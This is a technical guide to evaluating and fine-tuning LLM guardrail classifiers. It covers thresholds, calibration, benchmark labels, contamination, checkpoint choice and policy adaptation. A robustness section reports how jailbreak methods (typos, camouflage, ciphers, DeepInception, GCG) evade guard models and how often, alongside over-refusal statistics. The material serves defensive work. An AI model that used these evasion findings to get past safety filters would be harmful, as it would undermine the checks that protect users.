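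The choice of messages used to set the threshold also matters. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, compares thresholds set on 200 curated prompts with thresholds set on real users' prompts. It reports the false positive rate each threshold actually produces, for false positive budgets of 1% and 5%. A company that sets its threshold on curated, well-written prompts may get many more false alarms from real users.

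A threshold is also specific to one set of weights. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for language-model classifiers, recommends recalibrating on fresh legitimate examples after any change to the model or its instructions. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that keep their old threshold when the underlying model changes. It counts a classifier as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A fall is easy to overlook because users complain less, while more harmful prompts may be getting through.

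Some models produce scores too coarse for this method. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares text and image guards that write out their reasoning with guards that don't. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive limit. If 5% of harmless prompts all score 1.00, no threshold can flag just 1% of harmless prompts.

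Averaging several runs can improve recall at a strict threshold, but it takes more computation. In *ConformalGuard*, a single deterministic run of GPT-4o lost too much recall at the strict threshold. Averaging three runs raised recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, measures a model without choosing a threshold. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values, and these pairs form the curve. A model that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one has an AUPRC of 1. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful prompts, so AUPRC isn't comparable across test sets with different shares. It also includes thresholds that would block too many harmless messages for any real product. AUPRC helps find models that rank prompts well, but the company still needs to measure recall at its own budget.

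### Calibration of the probabilities

If a guardrail is well calibrated, roughly 90% of the messages it scores at about 0.9 are unsafe. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.9 but only 70% of its verdicts are right, its gap is 0.2.

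Two related scores are calculated from individual predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the label. Negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss on test data, and it penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, 12.7 and 12.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, but their negative log-likelihoods are 168.7 and 50.2. This suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some errors with extreme confidence.

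Miscalibration is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two verdict logits by one constant, chosen on validation data. In the study of guards for text and images, it lowered the ECE of the guard without reasoning from 4.3% to 1.5%. It doesn't change how the guard ranks prompts, so recall at a fixed false positive rate stays the same. A checkpoint that ranks prompts well can therefore be a good starting point even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

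### What the main test sets contain

Most published comparisons use the same few test sets. Some mix harmful and harmless prompts. Others contain only one kind, so they can measure either recall or false alarms, but not both.

| Test set | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real users' messages to a chat assistant, about 7% harmful | Human annotators |
| OpenAI Moderation | About 1,600 texts, 39% unsafe | OpenAI, under its own categories |
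| WildGuardTest | Plain and disguised prompts with replies; about 44% of prompts harmful | Human annotators |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts and replies; about 54% of prompts harmful | Human annotators, with language models helping to judge replies |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for attacking assistants | Researchers who selected the requests |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 unsafe prompts | Researchers who wrote the prompts |
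| OR-Bench | Mainly harmless prompts that look harmful | Language models that wrote and screened them |
| PHTest | Generated prompts that look harmful, marked harmless or controversial | Annotation of generated prompts |

ToxicChat is the closest of these to ordinary traffic, and its low share of harmful prompts makes precision and F1 sensitive to false alarms. WildGuardTest, the test part of WildGuardMix, is the most direct test of disguised prompts, but it is a weak test of generalisation for the many guard models trained on WildGuardTrain. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones, so it can reveal a weakness on one type of harm that an average score would hide.

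HarmBench can only measure recall. In a manual audit, *Beyond AUROC* found that HarmBench's labels did not reliably indicate actionable harm. The paper therefore counts each flagged attack prompt as a detection but does not claim that every detection prevented a harmful reply.

XSTest, OR-Bench and PHTest measure over-refusal. XSTest includes questions such as how not to "bomb" a test at school, and PHTest includes one about how to kill a mosquito. These prompts are much rarer in real traffic than in the test sets, so a guardrail that flags 20% of PHTest won't block 20% of the company's harmless users. The score measures how much the guardrail relies on alarming words. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so each extra false alarm adds 0.4 percentage points to the false positive rate.

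### When the test set has a different policy

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety datasets cover different risks and use different taxonomies, which leads to conflicting labels. A guard model can lose points just because its developers defined unsafe content differently than the dataset's creators did.

Suppose a public test set labels 300 of its 1,000 prompts harmful. The company's policy counts 250 as harmful, including 200 of those 300. A guardrail that applies the company's policy perfectly will have 200 true positives, 50 false positives and 100 false negatives by the test set's labels, for an F1 of 0.73. If further training moves a guard model from the test set's policy to the company's, its score on the test set will fall even though it applies the company's policy more accurately.

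Converting labels to "safe" and "unsafe" can add to the problem. Lek and colleagues count any label for harmful, toxic, policy-violating or refusal-requiring content as unsafe. This lets them compare many models, but an insult and a request for help with a crime get the same label.

Wang and colleagues built a common taxonomy with ten risk categories. They converted existing labels that matched it, had several language models relabel the unclear cases, and corrected labels by hand where the models disagreed. A company can do this on a smaller scale by relabelling a few hundred public prompts under its own policy. Reviewers should do this without seeing any model's verdicts, which may influence their own.

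### A current comparison of guard models

Lek and colleagues compared their LLaDA-Guard with twelve released guard models. The averages below cover three prompt datasets (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest) and three reply datasets. F1 uses a threshold of 0.5. The false alarms come from the harmless part of PHTest.

| Guard model | Average AUPRC | Average F1 | PHTest false alarms | ECE (×100) |
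|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 84.91 | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 84.83 | 23.0% | 10.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.58 | 83.23 | 19.7% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 82.75 | 19.8% | 13.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.59 | 82.33 | 26.7% | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 78.05 | 5.2% | 9.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.68 | 74.57 | 10.2% | 11.9 |

LLaDA-Guard leads WildGuard by only 0.08 points of F1, which is too little to rank them. They differ much more in over-refusal, with WildGuard flagging almost twice as many of PHTest's harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 has a lower F1 than either but flags only 5.2% of them, so the models differ partly in how readily they flag any prompt.

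Qwen3Guard has the highest AUPRC but only the fourth-highest F1, so it ranks prompts well but loses points at the threshold of 0.5. These scores come from its strict mode, which scores much lower on ToxicChat than loose mode. Using the Qwen team's loose-mode score for ToxicChat instead would raise Qwen3Guard's average F1 to about 85.1, just above LLaDA-Guard's. Loose mode would also change the other five scores, probably lowering some of them, but the order of the top models depends on the setting.

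A fixed threshold can be misleading. On one dataset of replies, the smallest ShieldGemma has an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of only 26.2. It ranks most unsafe replies above the safe ones but gives few of them a score over 0.5. A company that compared only F1 would reject it, although a lower threshold might solve the problem.

Lek and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because tuning it requires knowing the share of harmful prompts, which operators often don't know. That is a reasonable objection to tuning for F1, but setting a threshold to meet a false positive budget requires only a sample of harmless messages. A company choosing between these models should therefore use the table to make a shortlist and then compare recall at its own false positive budget.

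### Contamination or harder prompts

A test score means little if the model trained on the test items. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports checking for this overlap. Of the 900 prompts in an outside benchmark, 899 were already in the classifier's training data, because an earlier step had collected its test set as a source. The developers excluded that benchmark. Another test set had 149 of its 1,000 items in the training data, so they removed those items and kept the rest.

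Anyone who fine-tunes a guardrail can search their own data for identical text with little effort. The search will miss paraphrases and translations, and it can't cover the starting checkpoint's training data if the guard model's developers have not released it.

Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts but 33.8% on new ones, a drop that Young suspected was due to contamination. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%.

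Young's public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set has only 10, but the figures for harmful and harmless prompts can be used to distinguish a real loss of recall from the effect of this change in mix. For Qwen3Guard, recall on unsafe prompts works out to about 90% on the public set and between 29% and 36% on the new one, so its drop is real. For Llama Guard 3 8B, recall is about 21% or 22% on the public set and between 19% and 27% on the new one, so its apparent loss of 26 points is almost entirely due to the smaller number of harmless prompts.

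Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but so could the new prompts being harder. The public prompts include an explicit request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, whereas the guard models together misjudged 96.8% of the new prompts with a business setting. Some public prompts were also hard, and the models misjudged 56.9% of one public collection of real jailbreaks.

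The labels are also a problem. Young's examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because her grandmother has died, and a question about which household chemicals no one should mix. The second asks for ordinary safety advice, but the study places it among its boundary cases, where the models let through 87.8% of the prompts labeled for blocking. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.89), but that only shows that they applied the same definition of what to block, and Qwen3Guard's developers may well have had a narrower one.

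Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. The paper's evidence seems to favour harder prompts and a broader definition of harm as explanations, although some contamination may have contributed. A better test would reword each public request without changing its meaning or label. If recall fell sharply on rewrites that people found equally clear, memorisation would be a more likely explanation.

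Young also found that some guard models answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. A test script needs a rule for counting such outputs, and the rule should be the same before and after training. Otherwise a new checkpoint may seem to detect more harm only because it follows the output format more often.

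### Tests with altered prompts

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 13 guard models and two versions of a general Mistral model. It started from 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, then used alterations (typos, keyword camouflage, ciphers and veiled expressions) and attacks (jailbreak templates, DeepInception, CodeChameleon and GCG).

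Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the unsafe prompts in their original form. It missed 32% of the veiled versions, and 20% when the attacker could pick the most effective kind of typo for each prompt. Across all 15 models, a GCG attack with a single added token succeeded 44.5% of the time on average. The original prompts were unusually blatant, so models that did well on them might do worse on subtler requests.

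IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 3% of safe prompts in their original form, 40% to 62% with typos, and 99% with one kind of camouflage. It had apparently learned to flag unusual text, whatever the text asked for. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked it among the most robust models, because the Granite Guardian models seemed to resist typos and camouflage almost completely on those prompts.

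Bassani and Sanchez also ran the kind of rewording test that would help with Young's results. They rewrote the DeepInception template but kept its logic and the requests inside it. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the unsafe prompts in the original template but 55% to 98% of them in the new one, depending on the fictional scene. They concluded that its training data may have included DeepInception or something similar.

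However, the new template was probably harder in general. Llama Guard 3 8B, whose developers do not report training it on such attacks, went from missing 15% to missing 68% when the attacker could choose the best scene for each prompt. This comparison therefore does not fully separate memorisation from difficulty, though it does so better than Young's because the requests and their labels stayed the same.

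A guardrail trained on disguised prompts can raise the same false alarms as Granite Guardian. To check for this, a company should also apply every disguise in its test to harmless prompts, and set the threshold on ordinary harmless messages before testing any disguised prompts. If recall on disguised harmful prompts rises after training while the false positive rate on disguised harmless prompts stays low, the guardrail has learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones despite the disguise.

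## Guard model or general model: choosing the starting checkpoint

An experiment could isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint by training a guard model and its parent model on the same data with the same settings. Published results rarely isolate this effect. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that comparisons of guard models change several factors at once, including the base model, training data and fine-tuning method.

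Two experiments compared training a guard model with training the general model it was built from, and their results conflict. Meta's Llama Guard needed fewer examples than Llama 2 7B to learn a new dataset. Qwen3Guard scored lower than Qwen3-8B after identical training on conversations with AI companions. Neither experiment used adversarial training.

### Llama Guard and Llama 2 on ToxicChat

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in the same setup. With 20% of the data, Llama Guard performed about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. When both models had the same amount of data, Llama Guard could do better.

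The January 2024 version of ToxicChat has 5,082 training examples. If Meta's version was about the same size, Llama Guard needed roughly 1,000 labelled examples to match the score Llama 2 reached with 5,000. Only about 7% of ToxicChat is harmful, so those 1,000 examples would include about 70 harmful ones. A company that labels its own traffic also ends up labelling mostly harmless messages. Llama Guard had already trained on about 5,000 unsafe prompts.

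Llama Guard saw more labelled data in total than Llama 2, because it had already been trained on about 10,500 exchanges from Meta before the first ToxicChat example. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Meta's examples were more useful than ToxicChat's. This limitation hardly matters to a company, since Meta has already paid for the labels.

It's less clear what Llama Guard had learned that helped. Before any training on ToxicChat, it had an AUPRC of 0.626, while Inan and colleagues gave Llama 2 a score of zero because its output was malformed. Some of Llama Guard's advantage may come from having learned to answer in the right format, which a general model can learn from very few examples. Comparing Llama 2's logits for "safe" and "unsafe" would have shown how much it already knew about harm, even when its output was malformed.

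### LoRA-Guard's figures for the same models

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança et al., 2024) describes a guardrail that shares its weights with the chat assistant it protects. LoRA adapters and a small classification layer turn the assistant into a filter, and switching them off restores the assistant. The paper's first version reports a ToxicChat AUPRC of 0.81 for a fine-tuned Llama Guard and 0.78 for a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B.

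Elesedy and colleagues read both figures from the graph in the Llama Guard paper, according to a note in the appendix, so the figures are not a replication of Meta's result. They are useful mainly because Inan and colleagues did not print the scores as numbers. With all the training data, the guard model was only 0.03 ahead. Training on ToxicChat raised Llama Guard's score by about 0.18.

LoRA-Guard's own runs all started from general models. The table gives the median of three runs, with the gap between the best and worst run in brackets.

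| Model | Starting checkpoint | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, not trained on ToxicChat | | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard, full fine-tuning | Guard model | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning | General model | 0.78 |
| LoRA-Guard, TinyLlama 1.1B | General model | 0.88 (0.03) |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 2 7B Chat | General model | 0.91 (0.05) |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3 8B Instruct | General model | 0.90 (0.01) |

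All three of these general models beat the fine-tuned Llama Guard, including one with about a sixth of its parameters. The scores aren't directly comparable. LoRA-Guard read the prompt and the reply together, while Meta's scores probably apply to prompts alone. Elesedy and colleagues also trained for 20 epochs, kept the epoch with the best validation score, gave harmful examples extra weight because they were rare, and tuned the batch size and LoRA rank. Any of these choices could have contributed, and together they may have mattered more than the starting checkpoint did in Meta's experiment.

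Three LoRA-Guard runs from Llama 2 differed by up to 0.05 when only the random seed changed. If Meta's runs varied as much, one run of each model would not be enough to establish a lead of 0.03. The evidence that Llama Guard helps when labels are scarce seems stronger than the evidence that it still helps with 5,000 labels.

In the revised version of the paper, Elesedy and colleagues drop this comparison and train on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts with replies. They report an F1 of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA, compared with 0.85 for Meta's full fine-tuning of Llama Guard 2. But the general model also had a higher false positive rate, 15% compared with 10%. The two models also used different training and test splits, so these figures don't show which checkpoint was the better start.

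One result from the first version suggests a benefit of starting from a guard model that wouldn't show up in scores on the company's own data. Elesedy and colleagues trained general models on about 1,000 of OpenAI's moderation prompts and tested them on ToxicChat. Their median AUPRC ranged from 0.19 to 0.39, while Llama Guard had scored 0.63 without training on either dataset. The gap was much smaller in the other direction, where models trained on ToxicChat scored 0.79 to 0.81 on OpenAI's prompts, compared with 0.82 for Llama Guard.

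A guardrail that starts from a general model can therefore end up with little ability to recognise harms missing from its training data. Elesedy and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama Guard on OpenAI's prompts, so their results don't show whether a guard model would keep its broader coverage after the same narrow training.

### Qwen3Guard and Qwen3 on companion conversations

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail for AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. Its taxonomy has 13 categories. Some, such as hate speech and self-harm, are common in guard models, while disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity concern the relationship itself. For example, a companion violates the infidelity rule by telling the user it has fallen in love with someone else.

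The training data came from simulated conversations. One language model played the user, another played the companion, and a third, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which replies were unsafe. Each unsafe conversation supplied up to two examples. The conversation up to the reply before the first unsafe one counted as safe, and the conversation including the unsafe reply counted as unsafe. This produced 16,846 training examples and 857 test examples.

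Liao and colleagues trained three checkpoints on this data with the same LoRA settings and random seed. They reported accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe class and the 13 harm categories, so it also measures whether the guardrail assigns the right harm category. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy, the F1 and the test set's 528 unsafe and 329 safe examples.

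| Starting checkpoint | Type | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Unsafe recall (calculated) | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Guard model | 73.51 | 77.46 | 68.31 | 73.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 68.26 | 75.27 | 64.03 | 78.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard model | 66.98 | 69.86 | 59.46 | 62.1% | 25.2% |

Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, and there the guard model scored 4.57 macro-F1 points lower than the general model. Llama Guard 3 beat Qwen3-8B by 4.28 points, but Liao and colleagues did not train a general Llama model, so the lead may come from Llama Guard 3's safety training or from Llama suiting the task better than Qwen. A general Llama model might have scored higher than Llama Guard 3.

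It is also less clear than the F1 scores suggest that Qwen3Guard was the worse starting checkpoint. The model trained from Qwen3-8B caught more unsafe conversations, but it flagged almost half of the safe ones, while the model trained from Qwen3Guard flagged a quarter. The number of test examples they classified correctly differed by only 11 out of 857. The model trained from Qwen3-8B has a higher F1 partly because 62% of the test examples are unsafe. A filter that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 76.2, higher than either model's.

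Both Qwen results could come from models that rank conversations equally well and differ only in how readily they flag them. Choosing between the models would require comparing their recall at the same false positive rate.

The general model did better at naming the harm. The average F1 across the 13 harm categories is 64.7 for the general start and 59.2 for the guard start. Part of this gap has the same cause as before, because a missed conversation also counts as a miss for its category. For the safe class, the F1 calculated from the table is 55.7 for the general start and 63.5 for the guard start.

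Other features of the experiment add uncertainty:

- Liao and colleagues ran each checkpoint with one seed. The test set has an average of only 41 unsafe examples per category, and every category counts equally in macro-F1, so a few verdicts in a rare category can move the score.
- The labels seem to contain many debatable cases. When Liao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the guardrail's prompt, it matched only 72% of the test labels, even though the labels came from the same model with a different prompt. The original judge looked for one target behaviour in each conversation, so an example labelled safe may contain a different harm.
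- Training was short, with one pass over the data and about 530 updates. The learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ was a fifteenth of the one used for LoRA-Guard. A short run with small updates leaves more of the starting behaviour in place, so longer training might have narrowed the gap between the checkpoints.

The experiment also shows that a guard model's score before further training can be a poor guide to its score afterwards. Before further training, with the companion policy in the input, Llama Guard 3 caught about 16% of the unsafe conversations and Qwen3Guard about 30%. After training, Llama Guard 3 caught 74% and Qwen3Guard 62%, so choosing between them by their earlier scores would have ruled out the better starting checkpoint.

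Liao and colleagues tested the finished guardrail on two collections of real companion conversations, but only the version that started from Llama Guard 3. On one collection, its F1 was 59.3, compared with 30.4 for Llama Guard 3 with the same policy but without this training, so the training carried over to real conversations. There is no equivalent result for the two Qwen models, so it is unknown which of them would have generalised better.

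### When earlier safety training helps

The two experiments differ in how much of the guard model's earlier training was still useful. ToxicChat covers familiar kinds of abuse and harmful requests, and Llama Guard could presumably keep its usual output format. The companion policy had four relational categories on which both guard models scored an F1 of zero before training. All three models also had to learn a new output format, with the verdict and category code inside special tags.

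The companion set also had more than three times as many training examples as all of ToxicChat, and about 60% of its examples were unsafe. Starting from a guard model helps less when the training data includes that many unsafe examples.

Together these differences suggest that a guard model helps most when there are few labeled examples and the new policy is close to the one it was trained on. Both results fit this pattern, but the experiments also differed in model families, fine-tuning methods and measures. Testing it would require varying the amount of data and the distance between policies separately, using the same pair of models.

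Suppose the home-repair company labels 1,000 messages, and most of the harmful ones ask how to break into a house. Existing guard models classify such requests as criminal planning, so they need little training to recognise them in the company's traffic. A general model has to learn from a few dozen examples that a question about window latches can be harmful.

Now suppose the company also wants to block requests for instructions on altering a gas line. The people asking don't intend a crime, so a guard model has probably learned to classify these requests as safe. A general model has no such training to undo, and it may have learned in pretraining that work on gas lines is dangerous. The company should measure recall separately on the two kinds of request, because the average could be good even if the guardrail misses most of the gas line requests.

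One plausible reason for Qwen3Guard's low recall on companion conversations is that it still judges them by its old policy, but this can't be the full explanation. Llama Guard 3 missed even more of them before training and ended with higher recall. Llama Guard 3 may have adapted to the new policy more easily because it accepts a custom list of categories in its input, whereas Qwen3Guard's standard template contains a fixed policy. Liao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

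Further fine-tuning may undo earlier safety training, even if that training is useful. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies this risk with three guard models and 2,000 ordinary instructions.

### Whether guard models lose general ability

Safety training, which teaches a model to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", may also make it worse at understanding other kinds of labels, an ability it would need in order to learn a new policy.

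*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) provides some evidence. Its models, which are separate from the GLiGuard model described earlier, are small encoders that check text for harm and find personal data. Minko and colleagues trained three versions on 467,273 examples, then tested them, without further training, on tasks unrelated to safety. In Banking77, the model identifies what a bank customer wants from 77 possible answers. In SST-2, it classifies text as positive or negative, and in CrossNER, it finds names and other terms in text.

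| Model | Starting checkpoint | Average safety F1 | Banking77 accuracy | SST-2 accuracy | CrossNER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2 (209M) | General model, for comparison | 66.6 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 59.0 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni (209M) | GLiNER2 | 76.9 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 51.4 |
| Compact uni-encoder (147M) | mmBERT-small | 73.8 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 13.6 |
| Compact bi-encoder (145M) | mmBERT-small | 74.3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 14.7 |

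On Banking77 the compact guards scored between 0.01 and 0.08, and random guessing would score about 0.01. These models never had GLiNER2's broad training in classification and extraction, so their low scores do not show that safety training destroyed their general ability. They started from mmBERT-small, a smaller general encoder with a different architecture, and learned to match text with labels almost entirely from data about safety and personal information. One of them also encodes the text and the labels separately, unlike GLiNER2.

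The Omni version gives a better estimate of how much general ability safety training removes, because it has the same architecture and size as GLiNER2 and started from GLiNER2's weights. Safety training lowered its accuracy by 0.11 on Banking77 and 0.12 on SST-2, and its CrossNER score by 7.6 points, but raised its average safety F1 by 10.3 points. The losses in general ability are much smaller than the compact models' scores suggest.

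This evidence supports only a limited conclusion about starting checkpoints. Minko and colleagues did not train GLiNER2 or Omni on a new safety policy, so Omni might have recovered the ability it needed after a few hundred examples. The result may also not hold for models with billions of parameters. Still, it gives a company reason to check how a guard model handles new category names before assuming that it can learn them quickly.

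The same table gives some support for starting from a broadly trained model. After training on the same examples, Omni had a higher average safety score than either compact model. Nearly all of the advantage came from PolyGuard, a multilingual test, where Omni scored 58.9 on replies and the better compact model scored 49.9. On prompts from Aegis 2.0, Omni scored slightly lower than both. Omni's larger size, rather than its broad training, may explain some of the difference.

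### Guardrails built from general models

Roblox, the online game platform, started from a general model. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* describes Roblox Guard 1.0, which is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with LoRA on 384,233 examples. About 210,000 came from Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, and the other 174,000 were Roblox's own synthetic data.

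To make the synthetic examples, the team gave a language model Roblox's policy and asked for prompts that might lead an assistant to break it. Three other models wrote replies, and further models labelled them. Roblox's rules cover subjects that most guard models ignore, such as asking for donations or directing users to another platform. The team also wrote a test of 2,872 exchanges, and human experts labelled the replies.

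On this test, Roblox Guard had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 55.5 for ShieldGemma, 23.6 for NemoGuard, 15.1 for WildGuard and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. The other four had not been trained on Roblox's policy, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they would have worked as starting checkpoints.

An ablation is more informative. When the team retrained Roblox Guard without the synthetic data, its F1 on its own test fell to 20.3, within the range of the released guard models. This version was in effect another guard model, since it had learned only from public safety datasets. The synthetic examples of Roblox's own policy added the other 59 points. A guard model might have gained just as much from them, but the team did not try this. Llama Guard 3 would have been a convenient starting point, because it also derives from Llama 3.1 8B.

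Starting from a general model gave the team control over the whole training set. The team kept the original categories of each public dataset, so the model learned to apply several taxonomies instead of one. It also varied the order in which the model wrote its reasoning, verdict and category. If the company starts from a released guard model, it inherits the taxonomy and output order that the developers trained into it, and may have to train them away.

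Starting from a general model also had drawbacks. On the OpenAI Moderation set, Roblox Guard's F1 was 70.3, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 82.1 for ShieldGemma. On XSTest, it scored 86.4, compared with 94.4 for WildGuard. The version trained without synthetic data also failed to produce valid output on HarmBench, so a general model's output format can remain unreliable even after safety training on about 210,000 public examples.

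A general model can also be the better choice when the guardrail must write out its reasoning, because many guard models have learned to give only a short verdict. Training on reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. When the Roblox team removed the reasoning from its training data, F1 fell from 86.0 to 81.6 on replies in Aegis 2.0 and from 85.7 to 81.8 on HarmBench, but rose from 79.6 to 82.3 on Roblox's own test. A company that wants reasoning only to improve accuracy should first check whether verdicts alone work as well on its own data.

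### Choosing a checkpoint

The choice depends mainly on the size of the training set and how much the company's policy differs from the guard model's. To estimate the difference, a company can list its categories next to the guard model's and count how many of its harmful examples fall under a category the guard model already has. Running the guard model on those examples before training it further helps find gaps, but the companion results show that this is a poor way to rank checkpoints.

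The licence may settle the choice of checkpoint before other factors are considered, although its terms often depend more on the model family than on whether the model is a guard model or a general one. For example, Llama Guard and Llama both come with Meta's terms.

If the answer is still unclear, the company can train both checkpoints on the same examples. Collecting and labelling those examples usually costs far more than the training. In the companion experiment, the run that started from Llama Guard 3 took about 30 minutes on eight H200 GPUs, so each run would have been cheap.

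The numbers of labels in the table below come mainly from the ToxicChat experiment and are only rough guides.

| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 labelled messages or fewer, mostly covered by the guard model's taxonomy | Guard model | Llama Guard matched Llama 2 with a fifth of the ToxicChat data |
| About 5,000 or more, mostly covered by the taxonomy | Train both | Llama Guard's lead shrank to about 0.03 AUPRC, and the training method may matter more |
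| Many thousands, mostly outside the taxonomy | General model, with its guard version as a comparison | Qwen3-8B named companion harms better than Qwen3Guard, in a single run with more false alarms |
| Few labels, mostly outside the taxonomy | Create more examples from the written policy before choosing | Synthetic data raised Roblox Guard's F1 on its own test from 20.3 to 79.6 |
| The guardrail must explain its verdicts | General model, or a guard model that already reasons, such as GuardReasoner | Training on verdicts alone teaches a model to skip the explanation |
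| Meta's licence terms are unacceptable | Qwen3Guard, or a general model with a suitable licence | Models derived from Llama remain under Meta's licence |

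## Adapting a guard model to a new policy, domain or input format

A company that has chosen a guard model as its starting checkpoint still has to fit it to its own rules, subject matter and input. A workable order is:

1. Score the untouched guard model on the company's labelled messages.
2. Map the guard model's labels to the new policy.
3. Keep its chat template and change only the policy text inside it.
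4. Collect hard examples on both sides of the new boundary.
5. Choose which weights to train.
6. Mix earlier data into the new training set.
7. Set a new threshold.

### Scoring the untouched guard model

Before any training, the company should run the guard model twice, once with its original policy in the input and once with the new policy. The difference between the two runs is the effect of changing the policy text alone. The company should save the probabilities as well as the verdicts, so that it can tell whether a low F1 comes from the model ranking messages badly or from a wrong threshold.

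NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard models are an early example of how much the classification threshold can matter. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2024) trained Llama Guard with LoRA on 11,000 examples labelled under a new taxonomy. On the paper's own test set, F1 rose from 0.62 to as much as 0.85, but AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941. The original Llama Guard already ranked the messages almost as well as the trained version, so lowering its threshold might have produced much of the gain in F1.

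Some of the gain may also have come from the policy text, because Ghosh and colleagues tested the original model with its default taxonomy and the trained models with the new one. They also took their prompts from the same Anthropic collection as Llama Guard's training prompts, so the original model may already have seen some of the test prompts.

As the companion experiment showed, these scores are a baseline for one checkpoint and not a way to rank several.

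### Mapping the labels and keeping the template

Suppose the home-repair company starts from Llama Guard. The company's new policy lets customers ask how to force a lock on their own property but forbids instructions for altering gas pipes. The probabilities in this table are invented for the example.

| Message | Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe" | Llama Guard's category | Company's label |
|---|---|---|---|
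| Which of my neighbour's window latches open from outside without leaving a mark? | 0.82 | Criminal planning | Unsafe: burglary |
| How do I drill out the lock on my own shed? | 0.90 | Criminal planning | Safe |
| How do I move the gas pipe behind my cooker? | 0.02 | None | Unsafe: gas work |
| What does a gas engineer check before fitting a cooker? | 0.02 | None | Safe |

Renaming "criminal planning" to "burglary" labels the latches example correctly but mislabels the shed example, and no old category covers the gas pipe example. The company therefore has to relabel the criminal planning examples one by one and search the examples labelled safe for gas work.

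Mistakes in this step matter because the relabeled examples strongly affect training. With the correct label, the loss is 2.3 on the shed question and 3.9 on the gas pipe. Suppose a batch of 100 examples has five of each kind, and the other 90 have an average loss of 0.05. The ten examples then account for 87% of the total loss, so they dominate the first updates. If the shed question keeps its old label, its loss is only 0.1 and training reinforces the old policy.

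The AEGIS annotators could mark a message "Needs Caution" if it was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and about 13% of the labels were of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues trained a defensive version of Llama Guard that treats this label as unsafe, and a permissive version that treats it as safe.

| Model | AEGIS test: AUPRC | AEGIS test: F1 | OpenAI Moderation: AUPRC | OpenAI Moderation: F1 | ToxicChat: AUPRC | ToxicChat: F1 |
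|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.930 | 0.62 | 0.845 | 0.76 | 0.664 | 0.58 |
| Defensive version | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.844 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| Permissive version | 0.941 | 0.76 | 0.847 | 0.77 | 0.703 | 0.68 |

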